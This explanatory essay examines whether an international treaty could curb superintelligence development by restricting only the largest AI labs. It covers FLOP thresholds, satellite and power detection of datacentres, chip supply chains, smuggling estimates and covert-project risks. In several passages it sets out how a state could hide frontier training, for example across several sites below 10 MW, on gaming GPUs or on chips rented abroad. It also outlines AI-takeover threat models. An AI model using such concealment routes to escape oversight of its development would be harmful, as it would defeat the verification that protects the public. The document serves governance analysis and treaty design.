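# Could an international treaty limit advanced AI development by restricting only the largest labs?

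## What would the treaty restrict, and why do people disagree about whether it could work?

An international treaty on advanced AI would be an agreement between states to stop or limit the development of the most powerful AI systems, with some body to check that the parties comply. Its advocates are mostly concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They fear that nobody could control such a system, or that whoever did control it would dominate everyone else. AI research happens in universities, companies and homes all over the world, and no inspectorate could monitor all of it. One proposal would therefore restrict the largest labs, the few companies or state projects that train the most capable general-purpose models, and leave nearly everyone else alone. Whether that could work depends a good deal on how those models are developed.

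### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) explains that people write a fairly small piece of code, which adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers inside the model until the model starts to talk like a person. Nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a ban on superintelligence, but his description of how models are made is not partisan.

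The numbers are the model's parameters, and a training run is the computation that adjusts them on data. In the main phase, the code feeds the model a stretch of text, the model predicts the next word, and the code adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The code repeats this over trillions of words. Later phases also adjust the parameters, but they do so by rewarding good answers or success at tasks such as programming.

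Because all of this is arithmetic, engineers can count it. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as the multiplication of two numbers, and the total number of FLOP in a training run measures its size. A standard rule of thumb is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the total in FLOP, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to compute each guess and about four to work out the correction. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text: $6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{13} = 6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts often use as a unit for counting AI hardware, manages at most about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, and in a real training run perhaps 40% of that. A single H100 would need close to 500 years for the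 job. Five thousand of them would need about five weeks, and the biggest training runs are far bigger than this example.

A lab needs data, algorithms, staff and compute, which means computing power and the chips that supply it. Data can be copied easily, staff take what they know to new employers, and algorithms spread through published papers, emails and departing staff. Chips can't be copied so easily, and inspectors can visit the buildings where they are used for frontier training. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts and is of little use for such training unless it is housed with thousands of others in a building with cooling and a large electricity supply.

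Inspectors can see compute, but they cannot see algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. As methods improve, the capability a developer can get from a given amount of compute steadily rises.

### A ban, a cap or a duty to declare

A treaty that restricted only the largest labs by name would fail quickly. Yudkowsky points out that companies want more AI chips than Nvidia has to sell, so if a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips instead. Similarly, if one researcher stops, another makes the same discovery a few months later. The treaty therefore has to restrict the chips, or training runs above a certain size, regardless of who owns them. This affects the largest labs because they have the chips. The treaty also has to apply everywhere, because if Iceland alone allowed this training,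 a datacentre there could produce the same dangerous system as one in California.

Advocates have proposed rules that vary considerably in strictness. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an article for TIME magazine, Yudkowsky called for a ban with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and for states to track all sales of GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that includes the H100). His 2026 version would put the expensive specialised chips in a limited number of datacentres and allow their use, whether for training or running large models, only under international supervision. MIRI's Technical Governance Team published its own illustrative agreement in November 2025, amid what MIRI (2026) describes as widespread calls for a prohibition.

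A cap permits training up to a fixed size, set by a compute threshold, which is the amount of FLOP or number of chips above which a rule applies. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offers a draft text, with principles borrowed from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also calls the proposal a moratorium on dangerous AI development. The two descriptions are compatible because a cap below the size of the largest current runs amounts to a ban on frontier training, while a cap above them lets the labs continue for a while.

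The mildest rule would require states to declare their large datacentres and training runs. This restricts nothing by itself, but a cap or a ban would need the same information. Its weakness is that states could leave some out. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that international nuclear inspections concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although the weapon programmes behind the undeclared sites all came to light or ended before they produced a bomb.

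Inspectors also face a different problem under each rule. Under a ban, they only need to show that a forbidden run took place. Under a cap, they have to measure the run, and a lab can dispute the measurement. Under a duty to declare, they have to establish that the declared list is complete, which means searching for omissions that may not exist.

### The argument in four steps

Put as an argument, the case for aiming at the largest labs runs like this:

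1. The dangerous systems come from very large projects.
2. These projects are few, and outsiders can identify them.
3. An international body can therefore restrict them without tracking all AI research.
4. States have reason to agree to the restriction and to keep to it.

Critics dispute each step, and they respond to the first by saying that small projects may turn out to be enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that, in the long run, better algorithms are likely to let actors develop superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. Read literally, this is compatible with step 1, which concerns the first projects to develop superintelligence, but it suggests that step 1 will eventually stop holding. How much that matters depends on how long the treaty is meant to delay superintelligence. Governments that want five years to learn how to control such systems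 need step 1 to hold for five years. MIRI's agreement would postpone superintelligence for much longer, potentially for decades, and step 1 seems much less likely to hold for that long.

Hidden compute makes step 2 difficult. A company that tells investors about its datacentres is easy to find, but a covert project, meaning a large one that a state or company hides from the other parties, might spread its chips over many ordinary-looking sites. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, argues that verification, the process by which one party to a treaty checks that another is complying, makes enforcement at the AI frontier fundamentally different from earlier controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), writing about military AI, are less pessimistic. They accept that software is hard to verify but suggest some possible approaches,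 including intrusive inspections, rules about features that outsiders can observe (such as the size or weight of a weapon), and restrictions on computing hardware. Of these, only inspections and hardware restrictions could apply to a frontier model, because a model is a file and has no physical features to observe.

Step 3 is an inference from the two before it, and it fails if algorithms keep improving outside the restricted projects. Nobody knows how to track new ideas the way inspectors can count chips, and a limit on the size of training runs gives researchers another reason to look for methods that work with smaller ones. MIRI's own team accepts this. Besides limiting large training runs, its agreement would restrict certain kinds of machine-learning research, as narrowly as possible, and would draw on the experience of states that already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons.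 This is a major concession, because the attraction of targeting only the largest labs was that nobody would have to supervise research, and enforcing a list of forbidden topics requires some supervision.

Step 4 is about motives. An actor confident that it can build superintelligence first and control it may defect whatever the penalty. Other governments may not believe in the danger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways states might respond to advanced AI, and argues that all of them carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe except the one where states build the means to halt development and then use it. Barnett and Scher both work for MIRI. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews the book in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares predict that superintelligence would kill everyone. Kraus considers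 the matter open. A government that agrees with Kraus has much less reason to sign than one that agrees with MIRI.

### From 2009 to 2026

Before the large labs existed, people already disagreed about whether regulation could slow AI development. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) discussed authors who wanted such regulation and enthusiasts who replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat it, sometimes citing the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. Shulman asked which considerations distinguish the history of nuclear weapons from an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still, faster than people can supervise.

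Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that states have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but that an AI treaty would be harder to enforce. Another nuclear power is unwelcome, but deterrence still protects the other states. An AI project that sets off an intelligence explosion endangers every state, either through an accident or by turning a lead of a few months into a lead of many generations of technology. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large specialised plants, whereas AI research, in their view, needed only skilled people and computers. Verifying compliance would mean extraordinarily intrusive monitoring of both across every member's whole territory. Sanctions might also come too late, since a violator who succeeded in secret could be strong enough to withstand them.

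The point about late punishment still holds, but the argument about hardware has changed. In 2011, one reason AI seemed hard to control was that computers were everywhere. The case for a treaty on the largest labs depends on nearly the opposite claim, that frontier training requires large numbers of scarce, specialised chips. Chips now play the role in this argument that uranium plays in nuclear control.

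In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman then built a mathematical model of such a race, in which more teams and greater enmity between them can increase the risk of disaster. The TIME article and the draft compute cap both followed in 2023, after chatbots had led people to take the subject seriously.

Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* on 13 April 2026, after someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Much of the essay explains why such attacks are wrong and useless. Yudkowsky argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would only postpone the same outcome a little, not save 5% of the lives at stake. He thinks force could work if it were applied through law, so that it was predictable, avoidable and the same everywhere. If a state stole chips and built an unmonitored datacentre, he says, the treaty powers should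 tell it to shut the datacentre down and, if diplomacy failed, destroy it with conventional weapons. He cites nuclear weapons as a precedent. In the 1940s and 1950s some people thought that only a world dictatorship could keep them from spreading to every country, but for some decades at least they spread far more slowly than the pessimists had forecast, without a dictatorship.

A reply on LessWrong, where the essay appeared, agreed about the violence but rejected the treaty. It argued that such treaties may bind only states with little interest in breaking them, since North Korea signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons anyway. There is no consensus about the danger, and the climate debate suggests that governments may do little even after one forms. The states that would have to threaten airstrikes often make large commitments and then retreat from them. The reply also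 argued that chips are harder to control than uranium, because algorithms keep reducing the compute required and a determined state could spread training over tens of thousands of ordinary servers, which would be slower but much harder to monitor. Perhaps most awkwardly for supporters, it argued that a treaty with gaps could be worse than none, because the most careful lab would stop while the least scrupulous government continued.

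Both sides think a ban with gaps would save nobody, which is why Yudkowsky's version includes airstrikes. They disagree about whether anyone can close the gaps. Neither side offered a calculation about the servers. One reader asked what share of the world's ordinary processors a frontier training run would take, and suggested that even one per cent would be hard to miss.

### What "feasible" can mean

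People who call such a treaty infeasible may mean any of several things, and evidence for one claim often doesn't support the others.

People who doubt the treaty could work may mean that nobody could verify it. A treaty is technically verifiable if the parties can detect a serious violation early enough to respond. Whether they can do this is mostly a question of engineering and intelligence work, and Koonin's objection is about this question.

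Critics who say such a treaty couldn't work may mean that it would not last. A signed treaty is stable if each party does better by complying than by cheating, given what the others are doing. Good verification helps by making cheating riskier, but a party that expects to win outright might still cheat openly. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon twenty-one years after joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Whether that counts as failure depends on whether the treaty's purpose was to prevent the bomb or to delay it. The debate about AI has the same ambiguity. If one successful secret project would be fatal, a treaty that most states obey for twenty years would provide only a twenty-year delay, which some supporters would gladly accept.

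People who say a treaty could not work may mean that governments will never sign it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* lists reasons negotiations can fail even when verification is not the problem, including partisan obstruction, lobbying against regulation, a lack of will among top leaders, and negotiators who misread each other's red lines. In June 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China, the two countries that would likely have to lead one, according to MIRI's *The Coalition*. His observation describes politics at one moment and does not show that inspectors would fail or that a signed agreement would collapse.

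Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that even the political difficulty is as great as commonly believed. She asks what the obstacle is in practice, when several of the people who seem to be giving in to the arms race say themselves that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. That is a fair question for the heads of companies, but it is less persuasive to governments that do not share the fear. Aaron Scher, in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, claims more modestly that states have done most of the things in MIRI's proposal before in some form, though he adds that this does not make the whole thing normal or easy.

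More intrusive inspections would also catch more cheating but put off more signatories. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* therefore treats whether an agreement could be verified and whether states would accept the necessary monitoring as separate questions. This trade-off may be the best political reason for restricting only the largest projects. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, another response to Yudkowsky, argues that people will accept a body with power over sovereign states only if its task is very narrow. A body that only inspects a few dozen giant datacentres meets that condition fairly well, unlike one that can also decide which papers mathematicians publish.

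## Can a large AI project be seen from outside, and could a state hide one?

A treaty aimed at the largest labs assumes that outsiders can find them, and at present anyone can. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, ranked the largest AI datacentres in September 2026. Colossus 2 was the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts (MW), close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Its owner, xAI, operates it openly. A state that meant to break a treaty would try to hide its project, and its training run might be far smaller than the largest run Colossus 2 could handle. The treaty's compute threshold determines how small a prohibited run could be, and that threshold converts fairly directly into chips and electricity.

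### From FLOP to megawatts

An H100 delivers about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful FLOP per second in a real training run. Ninety days is about $7.8 \times 10^{6}$ seconds, so over that time one chip contributes

$$4 \times 10^{14} \times 7.8 \times 10^{6} \approx 3.1 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP therefore needs about 32,000 chips. Servers, networking and cooling roughly double each chip's own power draw, to perhaps 1.4 kilowatts (kW), so the site needs about 45 MW. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

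| Training run | H100s needed for 90 days | Power | Roughly comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{27}$ FLOP | 320,000 | 450 MW | Half of Colossus 2 |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 MW | A large factory |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | A large hospital |
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 320 | 0.45 MW | An ordinary office building |

The allowance for overheads is on the high side. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) assumes about 1 kW per H100, which would lower every power figure by nearly 30%, but this hardly matters when each row differs from the next by a factor of ten. The paper also collects the thresholds in published treaty proposals, where the strict ceilings range from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP. Some proposals would therefore forbid only projects that need a giant site, while others would also forbid projects that a state could run in an office building.

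A state can also use a smaller site by training more slowly. If it spreads the $10^{26}$ FLOP run over a year instead of 90 days, it needs only about 8,000 chips and 11 MW. Newer chips reduce the power needed too, if the state can get them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an improvement of about 1.6 times a year in chips' computation per watt. At that rate, chips three years newer than the H100 could do the 90-day run on about 11 MW, and a year-long run on less than 3 MW.

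### Cooling, power and construction

Nearly all the electricity a datacentre uses becomes heat, and the equipment that removes the heat sits outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, asked at what size this equipment stops looking unusual. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 MW of heat, enough to need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is therefore a good reason to investigate.

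An operator with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning, so photographs of the site would show nothing distinctive.

The best evidence on satellite detection comes from a test by Joshua Clymer, who built a classifier to pick out datacentres. It found every datacentre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size. Those four drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW, so the true limit could lie anywhere from 3.2 to 10 MW, and four misses are a small sample for estimating it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure for the detection limit rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure also depends on nobody hiding anything.

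A high detection rate also doesn't show how many false alarms a classifier produces. If analysts run one over 100,000 industrial buildings and it wrongly flags 1% of them, they have a thousand false alarms to check, and they can't simply visit the sites in a country that doesn't cooperate.

Electricity records have a related weakness. AI training draws power at a high, steady rate day and night, unlike most commercial buildings but much like smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. US officials identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The 45 MW site in the table would be smaller than the average mine on that list. A utility would notice the load but might not know what it was for.

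The foreign state also controls the utility. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that getting power records requires the utility's cooperation and that aircraft need access to airspace. A suspicious rival therefore has to rely on spies, informants and national technical means (its own intelligence tools, such as satellites). The two conclude that if a state actively conceals its sites, nobody can rule out a hidden one of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips that would give the same performance), though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. The 32,000-chip site falls within the range. It is visible if its owner builds it in the normal way, but a government that goes to great trouble might be able to hide it.

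A site may be easier to detect during construction than during operation. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examined an extreme case, a frontier-scale datacentre on the seabed. It could perhaps escape notice completely once running, but building it would require fabrication yards and cable-laying ships, which satellites can watch. According to the paper, evading a treaty this way would be much harder than the alternatives. Building on land also takes time, contractors and heavy equipment, so a rival that watches continuously has an advantage over one that starts looking after the roof is on.

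A large project also leaves traces through its staff, who have families, bank accounts and former colleagues. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), intelligence agencies would probably begin with the people and organisations most likely to do forbidden work, as they did with past weapons programmes, and might use financial records to spot hiring or chip rentals. The paper's outlook is not very optimistic, because chips and datacentres are the only inputs to AI with a notable physical footprint, and AI research needs relatively few chips. Covert research therefore looks harder to detect than past weapons programmes were. This is less of a problem for a treaty that restricts only large training runs.

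### Where the chips come from

The purchase of 32,000 advanced chips is harder to hide than a building, because so few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs the H100, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it. TSMC's most advanced production depends on machines that print circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that supply the processor with data. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a process called packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten write that TSMC's packaging process has no alternative of comparable scale or yield.

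The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, estimates that TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. The brief gives this concentration as one reason to check compute rather than data or algorithms.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that a treaty should track chips from the factory onwards and not depend on finding secret datacentres. They estimate that fewer than 20 factories matter. Most datacentres do no AI work, and some run classified government networks that no state would open to a rival. Koopmanschap and Barten add that secret factories cannot make frontier AI chips today, because the factories are too large and complicated to build covertly, and they expect this to remain true for some years. In the worst case, the treaty powers could halt chip production.

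If every new chip goes from the factory into a known datacentre, inspectors looking for hidden sites only have to find chips that left the factory before the treaty began. Those chips age, but perhaps too slowly to help inspectors. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, found that previous generations stayed in use for training frontier models for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on the generation that includes the H100. Labs retire old chips partly because competitors have better ones. A ban would remove that pressure, so a covert project could keep using its old chips until they broke.

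China is the main exception to this narrow supply chain, and also the country whose compliance the United States would most want to check. The US House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party says in a report that China still cannot make frontier AI chips at the scale, yield or sophistication it wants. The committee wants tighter export controls, so it has reason to emphasise this weakness, but the best-known Chinese attempt to overcome it supports the claim. Newser's *China Is Working on a 'Manhattan Project' for Chips* summarises a Reuters report on a prototype EUV machine, completed in early 2025 in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen. The machine could produce EUV light but had not yet produced working chips when Reuters described it. Thousands of engineers had worked on the programme over six years, with Huawei as a central coordinator. OODA Loop's *How China built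 its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*, which quotes the same report, adds that former ASML engineers built the prototype and that it fills nearly an entire factory floor.

If China had a working EUV machine, its chip factories would still be enormous, and foreign intelligence services already watch them. But a rival could no longer infer how many chips China had from what ASML, TSMC and the memory companies sold. The count would depend on inspectors inside Chinese factories.

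In January 2026 the United States reopened a licensing route for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an upgraded H100, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Legal sales add to the chips that anyone enforcing a future treaty would need to locate, but sellers will at least have records of them.

### Chips with no known owner

Epoch AI's public data on who owns frontier AI chips and where they are located are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million such chips, or 78%, to the company that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch's catalogue of large datacentres, which records where chips are, covered only 15% of the total, though it deliberately left out smaller sites.

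Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very loose, since a million H100s could support about thirty runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP at once, and nobody thinks one owner has them all.

Smuggling is a more direct test of whether governments can track chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has a strong interest in enforcing the rule. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers nevertheless brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's total compute, or 3% of the world's, and comparable to what xAI had at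 the time.

Epoch combined two estimates to reach this number. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations said had left legitimate channels, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, arriving at a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the probable number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles, which gave a median of 700,000. Epoch gave more weight to the first estimate.

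The agreement between the two medians is only limited reassurance, because both depend heavily on guesses. Epoch assumed that reporters and authorities had caught between 10% and 80% of diverted compute, with a median of 25% (a note in the same report gives 60% as the top of the range). It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 200,000 of the alleged chips arrived, a detection rate of 80% implies a total of 250,000, while a rate of 10% implies two million.

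Two cases account for nearly 90% of the alleged total in Epoch's database. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to press reports, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Most of the allegations in the database remain unproven, and Epoch acknowledges that possibly none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China.

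Other estimates are similar, though not independent. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, put the figure for 2024 alone at 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents. The ChinaTalk estimate started from the think tank's, and Epoch's market model also borrows from the think tank's estimate, so the three are closer to revisions of a single estimate.

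The 660,000 smuggled chips would be enough for about twenty simultaneous runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP if one project controlled them all, but no single project does. Resellers advertise to many customers, and selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China. The smugglers are hiding from the US government, not the Chinese one. If China joined a treaty and meant to comply, it could probably find many of these chips by asking its own companies. If it meant to cheat, it would have a supply of chips that are missing from American records. The smuggling evidence is therefore more useful for judging export controls against an uncooperative country than for judging a treaty that country has signed.

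Evidence from chip smuggling suggests that authorities tend to discover violations late. Epoch notes that they detect smuggling more easily than they intercept it, because once they catch a repeat offender they can reconstruct the earlier shipments. That helps with a prosecution but is much less useful if the chips have already trained the forbidden model. The Decoder, a news site, reported that US authorities have hidden trackers in some shipments to shorten the delay, and that resellers in China now check for them.

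A developer that rents chips abroad does not need to smuggle them. US export rules generally permit Chinese customers to use chips in foreign datacentres remotely, and Epoch's estimate leaves these chips out. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists rented capacity in other jurisdictions as a way around controls that depend on where the hardware is. Even if the building is visible and its owner has declared every chip, outsiders cannot tell from the air who is using the chips or for what.

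### Several small sites instead of one large one

The sizes in the table assume that a developer puts all the chips in one place. Labs do that because the chips have to exchange corrections to the model constantly, which is easier over short, fast connections. But a single site is not strictly necessary. Google trained its Gemini models across several datacentres, and researchers have developed methods in which distant groups of chips exchange corrections less often.

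Scher and Thiergart give the example of a 100,000-chip run divided among 20 datacentres with 5,000 H100s each. Each datacentre would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state that had the chips could probably hide all 20. If dividing the run made it 30% more expensive, a government determined to break the treaty could afford that. The 30% is only an illustration, and in 2024 most published experiments with divided runs were small. But even if the added expense were higher, the argument would hold as long as a government was willing to pay it.

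Seven sites of this size would be enough for the run of $10^{26}$ FLOP. Each would be below 10 MW, the level at which satellites reliably found datacentres in Clymer's test. A rule that covered only very large buildings would miss all seven.

Division has a cost for the cheat that the electricity figures do not show. Every extra site needs staff, equipment and a cover story. Suppose a rival has a 20% chance of finding any one site, and the chances are independent. The chance of finding at least one of seven is then

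$$1 - 0.8^{7} \approx 0.79$$

and one discovery might lead to the others through shared suppliers or personnel. Spreading the run out helps the cheat only if it makes each site much harder to find, not just somewhat harder. It may well do so below 10 MW, where the cooling equipment starts to look ordinary. The independence assumption also favours the inspectors, because a single good method of concealment could protect all seven sites.

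### Could ordinary processors replace AI chips?

Counting AI chips would be pointless if a state could train on ordinary servers instead, as the LessWrong reply to Yudkowsky claimed. A rough calculation shows how many servers that would take.

Suppose a server with two general-purpose processors and no special circuits for AI can do $10^{13}$ FLOP per second at best, and 40% of that in training. The 40% is generous, because ordinary servers usually have slow connections to one another. One H100 then does the work of about 100 servers. Thirty thousand servers could finish a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP in a little over three months, but a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would take them 26 years. To finish the larger run in 90 days, a state would need 3.2 million servers. At half a kilowatt each, they would draw 1,600 MW, well above the power draw of Colossus 2.

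Some recent server processors include circuits suited to AI, which might narrow the gap by a factor of ten, but the state would still need 320,000 servers. It could avoid a conspicuous new electricity load by taking over existing machines instead of building new datacentres, but those machines are doing other work and their users would notice losing them. The objection therefore has some force against a treaty with a threshold near $10^{24}$ FLOP, but very little against one near $10^{26}$.

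Gaming GPUs are a better substitute for AI chips than ordinary processors are, because they are more similar to AI chips and widely owned. Cryptocurrency miners have shown that owners can pool computing resources on a large scale. Scher and Thiergart accept that pooled gaming hardware could become a major problem for verification, and that monitoring it would intrude on ordinary people's privacy. They reply that whistleblowers or intelligence services would probably notice anyone who gathered enough of it. That seems reasonable for a frontier-sized run, but it is a judgement to which they attach no probability. Koopmanschap and Barten leave both gaming GPUs and ordinary processors out of their analysis, so their fairly favourable findings on chip tracking do not cover this risk.

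The treaty would also have to define an AI chip. US export controls define one by its total performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether its maker markets it for datacentres. American officials have already had to revise their criteria once. A treaty's criteria would also need revising, and many more governments would have to agree on the changes.

### How soon would anyone notice?

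*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists the usual reasons to expect that a secret AI project would be discovered: its compute and energy needs are hard to hide, employees leak information, and foreign intelligence services are looking. These reasons apply more strongly to a company than to a state with long practice at secrecy. The Soviet Union, for instance, ran a large biological weapons organisation, Biopreparat, for well over a decade in breach of a treaty it had signed.

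Such reasons are hard to turn into a number of months. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate what size of site outsiders could detect, but not how long the search would take. They also say public information gives little idea of what intelligence agencies can achieve by combining their methods.

The most specific public figures come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that in July 2026 published Plan A, a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose author contributed some of the proposal's text, summarises its analysis of covert projects. Under the plan, the United States and China would find the largest datacentres by their size and power use, and trace other chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could locate 98.5%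 of existing chips this way, and that a covert project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage.

Of today's 20.2 million chips, 1.5% is about 300,000, enough for nine runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP at once. If the treaty started later, there would be more chips in total, so 1.5% would be more chips too. The estimate also assumes much better accounting than exists now, since Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips alone is about 3% of the world's compute. Chinese cooperation could close much of that gap, but it would be least reliable in the case the estimate is meant to cover, where China signs the treaty and hides as much as it can.

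Accounting for 98.5% of chips would still be useful, even with 300,000 hidden. Under Plan A, supervised projects keep developing AI with the 98.5%, so a covert project would start far behind them. The same hidden chips would be more dangerous under a complete ban, because no supervised projects would be ahead of the covert one.

The length of a covert project matters because the chance of discovery accumulates. If a rival has a constant probability $p$ of discovering the project in any month, the chance that it has done so after $m$ months is

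$$1 - (1 - p)^{m}$$

With $p$ at 5%, the rival has a 46% chance of finding the project within a year and a chance above 99% within ten years. With $p$ at 1%, the figures are 11% and 70%. Nobody has published a good estimate of $p$, and it would not really be constant, because a project is probably most exposed while it gathers chips and builds. One that survives its first two years may therefore be safer than the formula implies. Still, even mediocre intelligence work would probably expose a ten-year project, whereas fairly good work would miss a one-year project about half the time. Plan A therefore depends heavily on the estimate of more than a decade, which holds only while the hidden chips are too few to train something dangerous quickly.

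## Why restrict only the largest labs, and where would the line fall?

The number of hidden chips a treaty can tolerate depends on what it forbids. If it forbids only enormous training runs, a few thousand hidden chips hardly matter, and almost everyone who works on AI can carry on as before. Leaving most people's work unaffected is probably the main political attraction of restricting only the largest labs.

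Very few organisations would have to comply. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai add to the total, but an inspectorate could still know every developer involved. Ball and Ramakrishnan are writing about American law, and they are partly concerned that regulators have little time or technical expertise to spare for AI. A rule that covers thousands of firms uses up both. Compliance is also harder for start-ups and universities than for companies with large legal departments.

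A narrow rule would also expose fewer secrets. Inspectors checking a training run may need to see code and data, which may include medical records. If they visit only a dozen firms, hospitals and universities can keep their records private. This advantage is limited, though, because those firms hold the secrets that rivals most want. Agreement should also be easier, because most states have no lab near the frontier and would give up little by signing. Nearly all the burden would fall on the United States and China.

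### Counting FLOP

Most proposals for an international agreement set the limit at an amount of training compute, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). Compute is easier to inspect than data or algorithms, and a lab knows roughly how many FLOP a run will use before it starts, so a treaty can stop the run before the model exists. Caputo (2025) adds that the relation between compute and capability has let regulators roughly predict what a new model can do and focus on the large companies best able to bear the burden of regulation.

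That relation is looser than it used to be. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4 took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train, nearly eight times the roughly $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ for OpenAI's GPT-5. Yet Grok 4 scored no higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It got 147.4 and GPT-5 got 150.0. The two scores are within each other's margin of error, and Epoch labels both compute figures speculative.

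Ball and Ramakrishnan trace the problem to September 2024, when the governor of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have regulated models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, and OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers. o1 did much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming, and it improved further when it had more time to think. That thinking happens after training, so a limit on training runs does not count the computation it uses. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at the same subjects and would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold. A firm can also run hundreds of small models together on one task, each of them below the threshold.

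Even how to count the computation used to train a model is open to dispute. If a lab uses one model to write training text for another, a treaty would need to specify whether the first model's computation counts towards the second's total. It would also need to specify whether a run that crashes and restarts is counted twice, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan think each of these questions has too many possible answers, and a firm just under the limit has an incentive to choose the one that keeps it there.

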